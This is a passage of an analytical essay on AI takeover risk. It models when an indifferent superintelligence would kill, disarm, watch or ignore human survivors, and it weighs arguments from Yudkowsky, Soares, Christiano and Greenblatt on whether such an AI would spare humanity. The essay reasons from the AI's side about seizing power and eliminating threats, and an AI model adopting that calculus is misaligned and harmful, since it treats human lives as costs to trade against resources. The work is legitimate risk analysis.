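| The AI already knows where everyone lives | 1,100 | 10,100 | 2,000 | 10,000 | Kill |
| Satellites costing 500 a year can catch 99% of attempts | 12,000 | 1,100 | 2,500 | 10,000 | Watch |

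In the third row, killing takes only 900 fewer drone-years than disarming. A strictly indifferent AI would kill a million people to save that amount, even though it is less than a ten-millionth of what the AI owns.

The same row shows a problem with Shulman's guards. Finding people makes up more than 90% of the cost of killing them. An AI that has posted a guard beside every villager has already found them, so attacking would cost only 1, while the guards cost 10. Guards can make people harmless at very low cost, but an AI that can guard everyone can also kill everyone, and killing them frees the guards for other work. Burning a body would release about 600 megajoules, enough to run one 20-watt guard for about a year, so the energy in the bodies hardly affects the comparison.

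Watching costs less when the AI doesn't have to find the villages. In the last row, the satellites look instead for the heat and power lines of a working data centre. They may not catch every attempt, since a saved model running on 45 kilowatts might not stand out from a village. If they missed half, watching would cost 6,000, and disarming would again cost the least.

Disarming survivors could also kill people, because an indifferent AI has no reason to evacuate a building before destroying the chips inside it. Many of the 20,000 people in the twenty groups could die, even if no drone came near the other 980,000. Anyone who insists on storing accelerators for a refuge should therefore keep them far from the people.

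Soares and Shulman touched on a milder version of this outcome, in which humanity survives but is confined to the solar system and "shackled forever to a low tech level". Soares agreed that he shouldn't describe this as humanity dying, but he thought it unlikely and declined to argue the point there. Shulman thought the AI would need few resources to avoid even those restrictions and could let people have a small share of what it had. With enough guards, people could keep their machines, although the AI would then be spending resources on guards when it could have removed the chips.

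### What dispersal adds to the bill

If the same million people lived in 10,000 groups of a hundred, with one group in ten still hidden, killing them would cost 119,000 instead of 11,900, and watching them would cost 209,000 instead of 20,900. Disarming and ignoring them would cost the same as before, provided the chips were still at only twenty sites.

Dispersal can save lives when survivors are dangerous, because it can make killing them cost more than an option that leaves them alive. If a challenge is a hundred times more likely to succeed than in the original example, the AI kills the thousand groups, at a total cost of 21,900. With 10,000 smaller groups, killing them would cost 129,000 and disarming them by taking the chips would cost 101,500, so the AI would disarm them instead.

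But dispersal can backfire if that other option is watching. An AI that would have posted guards around ten towns might find that guarding 10,000 hamlets takes too many resources. It would then choose among the three remaining options, and killing might take the fewest resources. Spreading out to escape an attacker also makes it harder for people to reassure the attacker that they aren't a threat.

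The AI could solve this by gathering people together. In Clymer's fictional story *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years*, an AI called U3 releases engineered diseases, and only 3% of humanity is left alive. The survivors are starving, alone or in small groups. U3's human soldiers drive through ghost towns, open attics and load people in hazmat suits onto trucks. Cameras and microphones constantly monitor the recruits who work for U3, and anyone who whispers about rebellion is gone the next morning.

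An AI that gathers survivors has to find them only once and can then guard a few places instead of thousands. A fully indifferent AI would do this only if the people were worth more to it than the resources needed to move and guard them, so being easy to collect helps survivors only while the AI has a reason to keep them. In the story, U3 has such a reason at first because it needs people to work on its production lines, and robots don't outnumber its human workers until 2031.

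Survivors gain little from being spread across many remote villages if those villages are in plain view. The Earth has about 149 million square kilometres of land. A drone that flies at 100 kilometres an hour and photographs a strip one kilometre wide covers 2,400 square kilometres a day, so about 170 drones could photograph all the land once a year. A farming village of a thousand people needs perhaps two square kilometres of fields, which it can't hide. The estimate of one drone-year to find each open village is therefore probably too high. People who live under forest cover or move around without leaving fields behind take much more drone time to find, but they are also the least able to threaten the AI. In the example with 10,000 groups, the thousand hidden ones account for 101,000 of the 119,000 drone-years spent on killing.

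An AI could treat groups differently. After it disarms the thousand groups in the original example, the remaining risk is worth 1 drone-year per group. Finding and killing a group takes 2 drone-years if it is in the open and 101 if it is hidden, so the AI leaves them all alone. If drones cost a third as much and the risk stayed the same, the AI would gain by killing the 900,000 people in the open and leaving the other 100,000. Outcomes like this count as survival under Greenblatt's standard, even though most of the survivors die.

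### Whether the protection lasts

Hiding is worth less to survivors as the AI grows. Let *c* be the cost of finding and killing one group and *q* the chance that this group takes everything from the AI. Killing the group is cheaper than ignoring it when

*c* < *q* × *L*.

A hidden group in the example costs 101 to find and kill. Before any disarming, its share of the expected loss is 10, so it is safe by a factor of ten. But *L* grows with the AI's industry. If *q* stays the same and industry doubles every year, the expected loss passes 101 after

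log₂(101/10) ≈ 3.3 years.

The arithmetic is the same as for heat and lost land. A group that is ten times harder to find gains about 3.3 doublings, the same as a group that can endure ten times as much damage.

Killing people should also take fewer resources in absolute terms. Armies usually weaken as they move away from home, and this effect, which political scientists call the loss-of-strength gradient, has protected many remote places. Goldstein sees no obvious equivalent in a conflict between AI and humans. Nowhere would be remote for an AI with factories on every continent, since even a valley far from any city might be quite close to an automated mine.

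The hopeful term in the formula is *q*, a hidden group's chance of winning. The group remains safe if *q* falls fast enough to offset both the growth of *L* and the fall in *c*. If *L* doubles every year and *c* stays constant, *q* must fall to about a thousandth of its starting value after ten years. Worn-out chips alone wouldn't reduce it that fast, because half of the stock might still work after six years, when the AI's industry would be 64 times larger. The AI's growing lead over any saved model might reduce it enough. The part of *L* that a rival could threaten might also stop growing, because a rival starting later on Earth could never catch probes the AI had already launched towards other stars at close to the speed of light.

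Growth also gives the AI a reason to wait. If its industry doubles every year, a killing campaign that uses a given number of drones would sacrifice half as much growth next year. An AI that can watch people or live with the risk for a year may therefore keep postponing the campaign. Whether anyone survives depends on which falls faster, the growth lost by killing them or the danger they pose, and nobody has good evidence about either rate.

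In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, a reply to Greenblatt, Levin thinks there is only an 8% chance that a superintelligence kills more than 1% of people but fewer than 99%. He expects that people who saw the oceans about to boil would resist desperately, and that either they would defeat the AI early or it would exterminate them to end the threat. He also expects capabilities to overshoot, as they did with weapons. For thousands of years nobody could quickly destroy a city centre, but within a few decades of Hiroshima humans could do it tens of thousands of times over.

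The first argument works well for a civilisation that still has armies, and it is a reason to expect heavy killing during a takeover. It is much weaker for people who have already lost and have no means to resist. The second argument barely applies to the hidden groups, because an arsenal that could kill everyone a thousand times over doesn't help to find them. If the killing stopped because continuing took too many resources, the survivors would also be a very small part of humanity, so many such outcomes fall outside Levin's 8%.

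Levin suggests that the AI might not calculate like this at all. He argues that when AI systems defy people today, they have usually lapsed into a delusional or malicious persona, and that a much more capable system might kill people even if doing so greatly harmed itself. A malicious AI wouldn't be indifferent, but a confused one could be. It might greatly overestimate the threat from a village, or miss a real threat. Errors in *p* matter most when two options cost nearly the same. In the original example, the AI would have to overestimate the danger nearly twelvefold before killing seemed to cost less than disarming.

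### Why stronger parties attack or hold back

The bargaining model of war that explained Weakville's trouble with its promises also describes when the stronger side prefers peace. In Goldstein's version, two sides contest resources worth 1. Suppose the AI would win a war with probability *m* and the war would destroy a share *d* of the resources. The AI can expect *m*(1 − *d*) from fighting, and the humans (1 − *m*)(1 − *d*). These add up to 1 − *d*, so peace saves *d*, and any deal that gives each side part of that saving is better for both than war.

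If the sides are evenly matched and war destroys 20% of the pot, each expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of the pot from fighting, so they could agree on any division that gives the AI between 40% and 60%. If the AI instead has a 99.99% chance of winning and war would destroy only 0.01% of the pot, it expects about 99.98% from fighting. The most the humans could offer it is 99.99%, so the AI would gain at most 0.01% of the pot by making peace.

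In this model, only the cost of war holds back the stronger side. Dispersal raises that cost, and the AI's growth lowers it. Goldstein accepts that the model stops being useful when one side is dramatically stronger, and compares that case to "humans who step on ant-hills". The model therefore suits the early period, when the AI could still lose a lot. The comparison of four options is more useful for a dominant AI, because the survivors have little to bargain with and the AI can take their chips without their agreement.

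On Goldstein's account, the early period looks dangerous. War becomes more likely when the two sides disagree about who would win, and an AI and its opponents would have no past wars with each other to learn from. He expects many people to be overconfident because they can only imagine an AI as a docile servant. Each side also has reasons to bluff. Survivors might want to look strong enough to be left alone or too weak to be a threat, and choosing the wrong one could get them killed.

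Strongland attacked Weakville because its advantage was about to shrink. Goldstein cites the political scientist Jack Levy, who found this motive much weaker when the rising side has little room to grow and is unlikely to overtake the leader. Most survivors are in that position. They may rebuild their towns, but the AI grows faster, so waiting usually makes it safer. The exception is when survivors suddenly become much stronger, for example by restarting a powerful model. Fearon argued that rational opponents can often bargain through gradual shifts in power, so sudden shifts are more dangerous.

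Israel's attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 is one of Goldstein's examples of a strike to prevent such a shift. Israel destroyed the equipment it feared and did not try to kill the population that might one day have used it. This is the disarming option, and it shows that a preventive attack doesn't have to exterminate the other side. But Iraq then began trying to enrich uranium in secret, and inspectors uncovered the full extent of the effort only after the 1991 Gulf War. An AI that takes people's chips would have to keep checking for more, and hidden programmes would make the checks less useful.

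### When neither side can bind itself

The AI's promises would be no more reliable than the survivors'. Suppose it offers to leave a town alone in exchange for its chips. Once the town hands them over, nothing stops the AI from killing everyone there. The chips also affect each side's future strength, and Goldstein argues that bargains over such things are unusually hard to strike. His own examples are an off-switch for an AI and the Golan Heights, the high ground between Israel and Syria. Whoever gives up either one is weaker in the next negotiation.

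Survivors who don't trust the offer have a reason to hide their chips as insurance against an attack, but hiding them can make killing the survivors the lowest-cost option. In the original example, if the chance of a successful challenge doubles and people hide the chips so well that a search removes only a tenth of the risk, disarming them costs 19,500, ignoring them costs 20,000 and killing them costs 12,100. If they hadn't hidden the chips, disarming them would have cost 3,500 and they would have lived.

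Enemies sometimes limit a war even when they can't trust each other. Goldstein illustrates this with a game in which each side chooses between limited and total war. If both choose limited war, each gets 0.4, and if both choose total war, each gets 0.1. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. So holding back is the best choice only for a side that expects the other to do the same. Survivors who believe the AI intends to exterminate them have no reason to hold back, and their attacks would give a weak AI more reason to exterminate them.

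The economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies reach such limits by settling on obvious boundaries that both can recognise without discussion. Water was one of his examples, because an attack across it is unmistakable, while any line on land is a matter of degree. An island could therefore serve survivors well, because they would know where they must not go and the AI could tell a fishing boat from an expedition to the mainland.

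However, Schelling thought limits hold best when each side can retaliate in kind. Goldstein points out that an AI may have no cities or civilians comparable to human ones, so people may have nothing equivalent to threaten. If the AI crossed the water, the islanders could do almost nothing in return. The boundary could prevent an accidental war, but it wouldn't stop an AI that had found a use for the island.

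Two AIs might find it easier to bargain. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* starts from a branch of game theory in which each player is a computer program that can read the other's code before acting. A program that can see that its opponent will keep a bargain has much less need for trust. Survivors can't read a superintelligence's code, and they can't show it their own thoughts. Destroying their chips in front of it would still help. In the original example, an open village would then pose a risk worth 1 drone-year to the AI, which would have to spend 2 drone-years to find and kill the villagers.

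## Testing whether the AI is fully indifferent

If better drones reduced the work of killing those villagers from 2 drone-years to 0.9, just under the risk the villagers pose, a fully indifferent AI would kill them all to save a tenth of a drone-year. An AI that valued the whole village at one drone-year, a ten-billionth of what it owns in that example, would leave the village alone.

So far the AI has had no such motive. To see how much depends on that, let *v* be the value the AI places on keeping people alive and *c* what it gives up by doing so, both as shares of everything it could ever obtain. It spares people if

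*v* > *c*.

An AI with *v* even slightly above zero might spare survivors if *c* is low enough, but an AI with *v* at exactly zero would not, however low *c* is.

### How a delay costs galaxies

To keep people alive, an AI may have to build more slowly on Earth or move its industry into space sooner. In the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt guesses that keeping people physically alive would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He thinks the delay would be the largest part of what the AI gives up, and estimates the total at well under a billionth of the resources that AIs will eventually reach. Christiano, commenting on *But why would the AI kill us?*, also guessed that the delay would be closer to a month than a year. He thought that people who expect AI to advance as abruptly as Yudkowsky and Soares do should expect a delay of hours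 or days.

It may seem odd that a delay costs anything, since nearly all the stars will still be there a month later. But the universe is expanding, and beyond a certain distance galaxies recede so fast that nothing launched from here could ever reach them, even at the speed of light. In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that about 20 billion galaxies, with at least 10²¹ stars, are still within reach. That region shrinks by about one part in five billion each year, as Ord writes in *The Precipice* (2020), so

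share lost = delay in years ÷ 5 billion.

| Delay | Share of reachable resources lost | Stars lost, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 1 in a trillion | 1 billion |
| 1 month | 1 in 60 billion | 17 billion |
| 1 year | 1 in 5 billion | 200 billion |
| 5 years | 1 in a billion | 1 trillion |

David Denkenberger, an engineer who co-founded an organisation that studies how to feed people after global catastrophes, put the loss at about a trillionth in a December 2025 poll on the Effective Altruism Forum. He too assumed a delay of around a month. At Ord's rate, a delay that long would lose about one part in 60 billion, so Denkenberger's figure is about 17 times too low, but the loss is still tiny.

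The estimate of a one-month delay assumes that the AI's industry grows very fast. Suppose instead that an AI limits waste heat on Earth to 1% of absorbed sunlight rather than 10%, and does the remaining 3.3 doublings in space, where each takes a year longer. Its expansion then starts 3.3 years late, and it loses one part in 1.5 billion. The loss is therefore still below Greenblatt's ceiling of a billionth, even if the delay is 40 times longer than he guessed.

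Most of this loss stops when the AI launches its probes towards other galaxies, because slower growth on Earth can no longer delay them. Soares suggests that burning the biosphere for energy could let the AI reach more galaxies before they become unreachable, but this only works if it burns the biosphere before the probes leave.

### Sunlight and the billionaire

An AI that surrounds the Sun with collectors also has to leave a gap for the Earth. The gap needs to be as large as the Earth's disc compared with a sphere around the Sun at the Earth's distance, which is

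(6.4 × 10⁶)² ÷ [4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹)²] ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (Yudkowsky, 2024) uses this figure to answer people who expect a superintelligence to leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so big. The French businessman Bernard Arnault had $170 billion at the time, and the same fraction of that is $77. Arnault will not send you $77 just because he would hardly miss it.

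An AI with ambitions beyond the solar system would lose much less from leaving the Earth its sunlight than from the delay. If its industry doubles every year, losing 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output sets it back by about a fiftieth of a second. In the long run, it gives up about half a billionth of the output of one star out of 10²¹. Denkenberger adds that the AI would also have to direct its collectors' waste heat away from the Earth, which he considers negligible too.

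Human bodies need far less energy than the Earth receives. Yudkowsky points out that a person runs on about 100 watts, so humanity runs on 800 gigawatts. The sunlight reaching the Earth is some 200,000 times that. Growing food and keeping air breathable would take more energy, but an AI that wanted only to keep people alive could do so while taking most of the Earth's sunlight.

### Two readings of a small number

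Christiano expects even a slight preference about humans to outweigh a loss of resources this small. He argues that most people would spend far more than a trillionth of their resources on all sorts of things they hardly care about, such as treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

Yudkowsky draws the opposite lesson. Arnault's wealth means he could easily spend $77 on an expensive biscuit, but whether he would depends almost entirely on whether he wants to. Even if he spent $77 on one thing after another until he was broke, he would buy fewer than three billion things, and there are many more possible things than that.

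Readers objected to the example of Arnault refusing to give $77 to a stranger. He has given large sums to charity, so anyone who predicted that such a rich man would spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. He also refuses the stranger partly because billions of other people could ask for the same, whereas humanity wants only one Earth. Another reader replied that this makes humans sound more special than they are. An AI might be the last of a hundred generations of AIs, each with as good a claim to its own planet as humanity has, and people have not set aside land for the Neanderthals.

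Yudkowsky was attacking the claim that the size of the solar system protects people from an AI that doesn't care about them. He is right about that, because if *v* is zero, no *c* above zero is small enough to protect them. Christiano addresses a different question, claiming that *v* is probably not zero. A small *c* can't give an AI a motive to spare people, but it means a very weak motive would be enough. At Ord's rate, an AI that valued human survival at a billionth of everything it could have would value it at 60 times what it would lose by a month's delay.

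### Values left over from training

Developers train AIs on human writing and reward them for helping people, so some regard for people might remain in an AI that later takes over. Christiano finds it hard to think of a mind that would reliably have no concern for the civilisation that created it, since preferences seem to form messily. A mind with many motives is less likely to be completely indifferent than one that values only paperclips. In an invented example, if an AI had a thousand independent drives and each had a 0.1% chance of including some concern for people, there would be a 63% chance that at least one did.

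Soares writes in *But why would the AI kill us?* that making an AI care a tiny bit is "almost as hard as the entire alignment problem", meaning the problem of giving an AI the goals its developers intend. A reader of Greenblatt's notes similarly argued that if developers had managed to give an AI real concern for people, it probably wouldn't have seized power.

A takeover shows that the AI wanted power more than it wanted to respect human wishes. That limits how much it can value people (*v*), but *v* could still be above zero. An AI that placed a millionth of all value on people would still take over to get the rest. Afterwards, it would accept a loss up to 60,000 times as large as the loss from a month's delay to keep them alive.

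Both sides cite how humans treat animals as evidence. Christiano argues that people care a little about what cows themselves want, and would together spend more than a millionth of their resources on the wishes of whatever weak creatures existed. Soares replies that people keep cows mainly because they can't yet turn the same matter into something more useful. Horse numbers fell sharply once there were cars, but horses did not disappear, because it was enough that a minority of people like having them around.

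The most serious objection is about the kind of caring, not the amount. In *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page of their online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that "Caring about us in the right way is a narrow target." An AI that spent a billionth of its resources on giving free people what they want might grant every wish without safeguards until somebody wished for everyone's death. It might enforce the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or decide that all animals count as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals.

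An AI's other preferences could also distort any concern it has for people. People who love nature might still rid it of parasites if they could, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans might want to edit them first. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, and expect that a real AI would not come even this close to preserving humans. Some readers of Yudkowsky's essay worried more about these outcomes than about extinction, since an AI that cares about people in the wrong way could do worse than kill them.

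Christiano thinks the target is wider than this. He argues that someone who tries to help a creature and finds that it hates the help will normally try something else, and doesn't need a complete theory of what is good for the creature to avoid murdering it. In the same exchange, Soares moved somewhat from expecting an AI to kill people towards expecting it to keep and warp them. That could still count as an extinction by Greenblatt's standard.

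Humans might survive even if the AI did not want them to exist. One reader of Soares's post suggested that an AI might pick up from human culture a reluctance to trample on creatures that are already there. Such an AI would never create people, but it would try not to harm the ones it found. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI could get almost anything it might value in people more efficiently from something else. An AI that wanted interesting company, for example, could build better company. Their argument doesn't apply to a wish to leave existing people alone, because the AI couldn't satisfy that wish by replacing them.

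*Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* argues against the hope that a superintelligence would keep people to study, since it could design minds far more fascinating than ours. If it valued humans as relics of its own history, it could store a record of how their atoms were arranged, which would take up less space than a village and require no food.

### Trade with humans and with aliens

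Survivors might hope that the AI would spare them in exchange for their work. Economists have known since David Ricardo that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania. If Freedonia bakes all the buns and Sylvania makes most of the hot dogs, Freedonia saves an hour of work and Sylvania saves five.

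But this calculation assumes that the Sylvanians keep their land. Freedonia might gain much more than an hour's work by driving them off it. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but many were slaughtered because their work was worth less than their feed. Similarly, an AI that can use any field better than a farmer can has little reason to buy the farmer's potatoes instead of taking the field.

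An AI that places no value on people could still keep them for trade or science, or because it isn't sure how other powerful beings would react if it killed them. If it expands for billions of years, it could meet aliens with powerful AIs of their own, and some of them might want humans alive and offer something in return. Shulman raised this possibility when he objected that Soares's idea of indifference left too much out.

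One reader of Yudkowsky's essay compared humanity to an artwork that costs its owner a dollar a year to store. An owner who doesn't like the artwork might still keep it in case a buyer turns up. If an AI sees a one-in-a-thousand chance of meeting a buyer for humanity, a month's delay to preserve humanity is worthwhile as long as the buyer would pay more than one part in 60 million of what the AI could otherwise have. That is about 300 galaxies, a high price for one species, though perhaps not for a civilisation that owns billions of galaxies and likes collecting.

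The same reader thought that killing its creators would mark an AI as untrustworthy and make other AIs reluctant to bargain with it. Another replied that an AI would regard humans as a type of rock, since they have no power to negotiate, so betraying them wouldn't hurt its reputation. The first reader answered that an AI can't know in advance how any aliens it meets will judge the killing, and that it might need millions of years to be sure there are none. The reader added that the more of space the AI controlled, the less the Earth's atoms would matter to it.

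An AI could preserve humans as digital records without leaving anyone alive on Earth. In the most plausible survival story that Yudkowsky and Soares know of, an AI kills everyone but keeps their records, then meets aliens in space and sells them a copy. The aliens run the humans as software in what the two call an alien zoo. The prospect of such a sale would give the AI a reason to scan people before killing them, but it would have a reason to spare them only if the buyer insisted on people who had never stopped living.

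### Deals with minds the AI will never meet

Some researchers think an AI could have a reason to spare people even if it never meets anyone who cares about them. Suppose that in some unreachable part of a very large universe, another civilisation kept control of its AI and wants species like its own to survive everywhere. It can't send a message here, but it can work out how AIs elsewhere are likely to reason. If an AI would spare its creators, the civilisation can use some of its resources on things that AI wants. An AI here that expects this has a reason to spare its own creators. Philosophers call this acausal trade, because neither side ever affects the other.

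Christiano describes a version that relies on simulations. Humans who succeeded elsewhere could simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have beaten humanity, then give resources to those that behave kindly. An AI that has just taken over can't rule out being in one of these tests. If the reward is worth a thousandth of what it would get from a real victory, the AI should accept a month's delay if it thinks the chance of being tested is above one in 60 million.

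A related idea is evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). An AI's choice is evidence about what similar reasoners choose elsewhere. If it makes small concessions to values common among civilisations, it can expect others to make small concessions to its values. Christiano thinks this would be enough to make an AI care very slightly about anything that matters a great deal to an evolved species.

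Soares says ECL has looked like mumbo-jumbo whenever he has tried to examine it closely. He also thinks sparing humans would face too much competition from other causes. Distant benefactors could just as well pay an AI to build giant gold obelisks, and their spending has to be divided among a vast number of causes. Greenblatt replies, in effect, that most powerful beings needn't care about humans. Because sparing humans costs so little, a tiny fraction of these beings could be enough if each spent a modest share of its wealth.

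These arguments depend on the AI accepting an unusual theory of rational choice in time. Greenblatt noted in the comments on Soares's post that an AI might not take such trades into account until it was too late. The arguments also depend on another civilisation having kept control of its AI. A reader who thinks that nearly every civilisation loses control should expect few benefactors, so the arguments offer the least hope to the most pessimistic readers. Still, they don't require any success in giving our own AI good values, so they are partly independent of the hope that training leaves some kindness behind.

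### When killing people would help the AI win

A tiny motive to spare people is enough only if sparing them requires a tiny sacrifice, so Greenblatt expects it to protect people much better from industrial expansion than from the takeover itself. An AI would accept a serious risk of losing for people's sake only if their lives were among its main priorities.

Suppose that releasing a pandemic would raise an AI's chance of a successful takeover from 98% to 99%. By holding back, the AI would lose one part in a hundred of everything it could expect to gain, which is 600 million times what it would lose from a month's delay. The table compares several such losses with a motive worth a billionth of the AI's potential resources. All the cases except the month's delay are invented.

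| Why the AI would harm people | Cost of sparing them | Is a motive worth a billionth enough? |
|---|---|---|
| To start expanding a month sooner, with no rivals | 1 in 60 billion | Yes, 60 times over |
| To remove a one-in-a-trillion risk of losing everything | 1 in a trillion | Yes, 1,000 times over |
| To gain a month when it values the future 1% less each year | 1 in 1,200 | No, too weak by a factor of about 800,000 |
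| To raise its chance of taking over by one percentage point | 1 in 100 | No, too weak by a factor of 10 million |
| To keep level with an equal rival AI | 1 in 70 | No, too weak by a factor of about 14 million |

Survivors who pose a one-in-a-trillion risk are like the villagers without chips. The same people could be in mortal danger during the takeover and fairly safe a few years later, even if the AI's attitude toward them stayed the same.

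### Impatience, competition and neglect

Even a month's delay would matter to some AIs. If an AI values each year's results 1% less than the previous year's, waiting a month reduces the value it gets by about one part in 1,200. Greenblatt notes that such an AI also has less reason to take over, because much of the value would be lost by the time it won, and that it would be more willing to accept a deal from humans. Impatience might even help people a little, because an AI that discounts the far future cares less about distant galaxies, so a fixed concern for people alive today would count for relatively more.

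Competition between AIs is more dangerous. Suppose two equal AIs have industries that double every year, and they will divide the universe in proportion to the size of those industries. If one waits a month for the sake of humans, the other ends up about 6% larger, and the one that waited gets 48.6% of the universe instead of 50%. If their industries double every month, the same delay reduces its share to a third. Christiano points out that AIs as a group gain almost nothing from going a few days faster, while a single AI can gain a great deal at the others' expense.

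If both AIs waited, neither would fall behind the other, and the total loss would again be one part in 60 billion. So they would benefit from agreeing to spare people, if each cared slightly about them and could check what the other was doing. But as a reader of Soares's post remarked, several AIs could divide up the universe and forget to include humanity in the negotiations.

An AI might also neglect to spare people. Neglect protects survivors who pose only a slight threat, but it kills them when the AI's factories are heating the planet, because the AI would have to decide to stop the heating. Greenblatt thinks it plausible but unlikely that an AI would understand its own slight wish to keep people alive and still not act on it. An AI running a vast industrial expansion may have more attention for tiny priorities than a human organisation does.

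An AI can also care whether people survive, but too little to save them. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay imagined an AI that would pay a dollar for each person's survival. A dollar may be plenty while the Earth is intact, because a habitable planet gives people most of what they need for free. Once other AIs start dismantling the Earth, air and food become expensive manufactured goods, and a dollar doesn't buy a place in a space habitat. An AI that cares only slightly can therefore do much more for people if it acts before the planet is gone.

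### What being spared might look like

Greenblatt says the AI could spare people with the fewest resources by keeping them as computer copies, which would take perhaps a trillionth of what it has. Keeping their bodies alive would take more, and preserving the Earth more still, though he thinks even that would probably take less than a billionth. Denkenberger's poll listed other possibilities, such as a thousand people living in a space station, or a thousand in a bunker who later repopulate an overheated Earth.

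| Form of sparing | Who supplies the food | Would knowing how to live off the land help? |
|---|---|---|
| Computer copies | Nobody; they need only electricity | No |
| People frozen until the Earth recovers | Nobody at first, then the people themselves | Only after they wake |
| A space station | The AI, or gardens that depend on its machines | Hardly |
| A shelter on a ruined Earth | The AI, until people can live outside | Only after they leave |
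| A damaged but livable Earth | The people themselves | Yes, it could decide who lives |
| An Earth the AI looks after | Farmers as now, or the AI | Less than today |

In most rows, the AI decides who survives. If it chose a thousand people at random from 8.2 billion, each person would have about a one-in-eight-million chance of being chosen. A goatherd in the Sahara would have the same odds as an accountant in Rotterdam, and could have worse odds if the AI took whoever was easiest to collect.

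Søren Elverlin, who responded to the poll, doubted that arrangements of this kind would last. He thought that people who are powerless, worthless and in the way of those in power end up dead. That describes people nobody values at all, whereas an AI with a small motive does value them slightly. But he is right that they could not hold the AI to its choice. If the AI had a 1% chance each year of changing its mind and getting rid of them, they would have a 5% chance of lasting 300 years. At 0.1% a year, the chance would be 74%.

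People in a station also depend on the AI's continuing effort. If it loses interest and turns off the air supply, they die within days. People on a livable Earth only need the AI to leave them alone, so an AI that forgets about them may do them no harm, as long as it has already stopped expanding there.

Food reserves and refuges could matter most if the AI leaves Earth damaged but livable and doesn't feed anyone. It might do this because it is reluctant to wipe people out but has no wish to look after them. The survivors might face lost farmland, a hotter climate and no trade. They would need stored food for the first years and then crops that could grow in the new conditions. They would have to adapt only once, unlike people facing an industry that never stops growing.

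People's ability to adapt could also affect what the AI decides. If they could survive only 0.7 °C of warming, an AI that wanted to keep them alive would have to stop increasing its waste heat on Earth at 1% of absorbed sunlight. If they could survive 7 °C, it could continue to 10%. In the earlier example, where each doubling took a year longer in space, that difference saves the AI 3.3 years of delay, or one part in 1.5 billion of what it could have. An AI that valued human survival at one part in two billion would reject the longer delay but might accept the shorter one, in which case people would survive because they could tolerate more heat.

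An AI with a somewhat stronger motive to spare people would have kept Earth cooler, even at some loss to its other goals, if people needed that to survive. But if it knew people could endure 7 °C of warming, it might heat the planet that much and leave them to live with it.

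## Working out how much adaptability changes the odds

The two things that matter most to survivors are whether the damage to the Earth stops in time and whether the AI leaves them alone. They have little control over either. Each may or may not happen, so there are four cases.

| | The AI leaves survivors alone | The AI removes survivors |
|---|---|---|
| The damage stops while the Earth is livable | Adaptability can decide whether anyone lives | Hiding postpones death |
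| The damage continues until the Earth is unlivable | Endurance and shelter postpone death | People die of whichever reaches them first |

Adaptability determines whether people survive only in the top-left case. In the other three, it helps them survive longer, by months to decades depending on how fast the AI's industry doubles.

Let *s* be the chance that the damage stops in time, and *q* the chance that the AI then leaves survivors alone. (In the survival formula at the start, *s* stood for the opposite, the chance that side effects kill everyone.) Let *d* be the difference that adaptability makes when both of these go well. Then

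gain = *s* × *q* × *d*.

We can estimate *d* by imagining a hundred takeovers that all end in the top-left case. If people as they are would last 300 years in 90 of them, but people who couldn't move, build shelters or change what they eat would last that long in only 70, *d* is 0.2.

None of the three numbers can exceed 1, so the gain can't exceed the smallest of them. If *s* is 5%, even perfect adaptability adds at most five percentage points to the chance of survival. Evidence that people are hardy and inventive bears only on *d*, so it can't settle the dispute by itself.

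*d* is also small if people would die on a ruined Earth however well they adapted, or if they would live without adapting much on an Earth that the AI looks after. It is largest when conditions are harsh but people can still cope by changing how they live.

### Three sets of values

The values in this table are guesses, chosen to show how wide the range is.

| View of adaptability | *s* | *q* | *d* | Gain in the chance of survival |
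|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.5 points |
| Middling | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 8 points |
| Favourable | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 40 points |

The pessimistic *s* comes from a reader of the Redwood Research notes, who put the chance that an AI would care about people even a little at no more than 10 to 15%. An AI that doesn't care has little reason to stop its factories. The favourable *s* and *q* are each one minus Greenblatt's figure, and the favourable *d* assumes that half of the livable outcomes are so harsh that only people who changed how they lived would survive.

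The highest gain is 80 times the lowest. Between those two rows, *s* differs by a factor of 8.5, *d* by a factor of 5, and *q* by a factor of less than 2. Someone with these doubts should put most of their effort into working out whether the expansion stops, and little into whether drones would hunt villagers.

A planner needs a smaller *d*, because people can already adapt and a food store only adds to that ability. If a programme of stores and refuges raises the chance of lasting 300 years from 90% to 92% in the top-left case, the gain in the middling row is 0.8 percentage points. If the chance of a takeover is 10%, the programme improves humanity's overall chances by 0.08 percentage points, or one in 1,250.

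The short formula treats *s* and *q* as fixed, but adaptability can change both. Let *a* be the chance of lasting 300 years in the top-left case, and mark each number with 1 if people adapt and 0 if they don't. The full version is

gain = *s*₁*q*₁*a*₁ − *s*₀*q*₀*a*₀.

In an earlier example, each doubling of industry brought a 5% chance that the AI would stop expanding on Earth. If people die at 7 °C of warming, there are 9.2 doublings in which the AI could stop before then, so *s* is 38%. Shelters that work at 54 °C raise that to 12.6 doublings, so *s* is 48%. If the shelters also raise *a* from 70% to 90%, and *q* is 80% either way, the gain is 13 points. The short formula, which keeps *s* at 38%, gives a gain of only 6 points. But such shelters would need a large power supply and probably computers. If the AI treats those as enough of a threat that *q* falls to 50%, the gain shrinks to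 less than half a point.

### Greenblatt's estimate by cause

The most detailed published estimate is Greenblatt's. Given an AI takeover, he puts extinction at about 25% and expects about half of the people now alive to die. The second figure includes the first. In the 75% of cases where humanity survives, he expects about 35% of people to die, and

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 51%.

He describes the notes as "pretty low-effort", and the numbers are best read as one informed person's guesses. They are useful here mainly because he splits them by cause.

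| Cause | Chance of extinction | Other figures for deaths | What adaptability could change |
|---|---|---|---|
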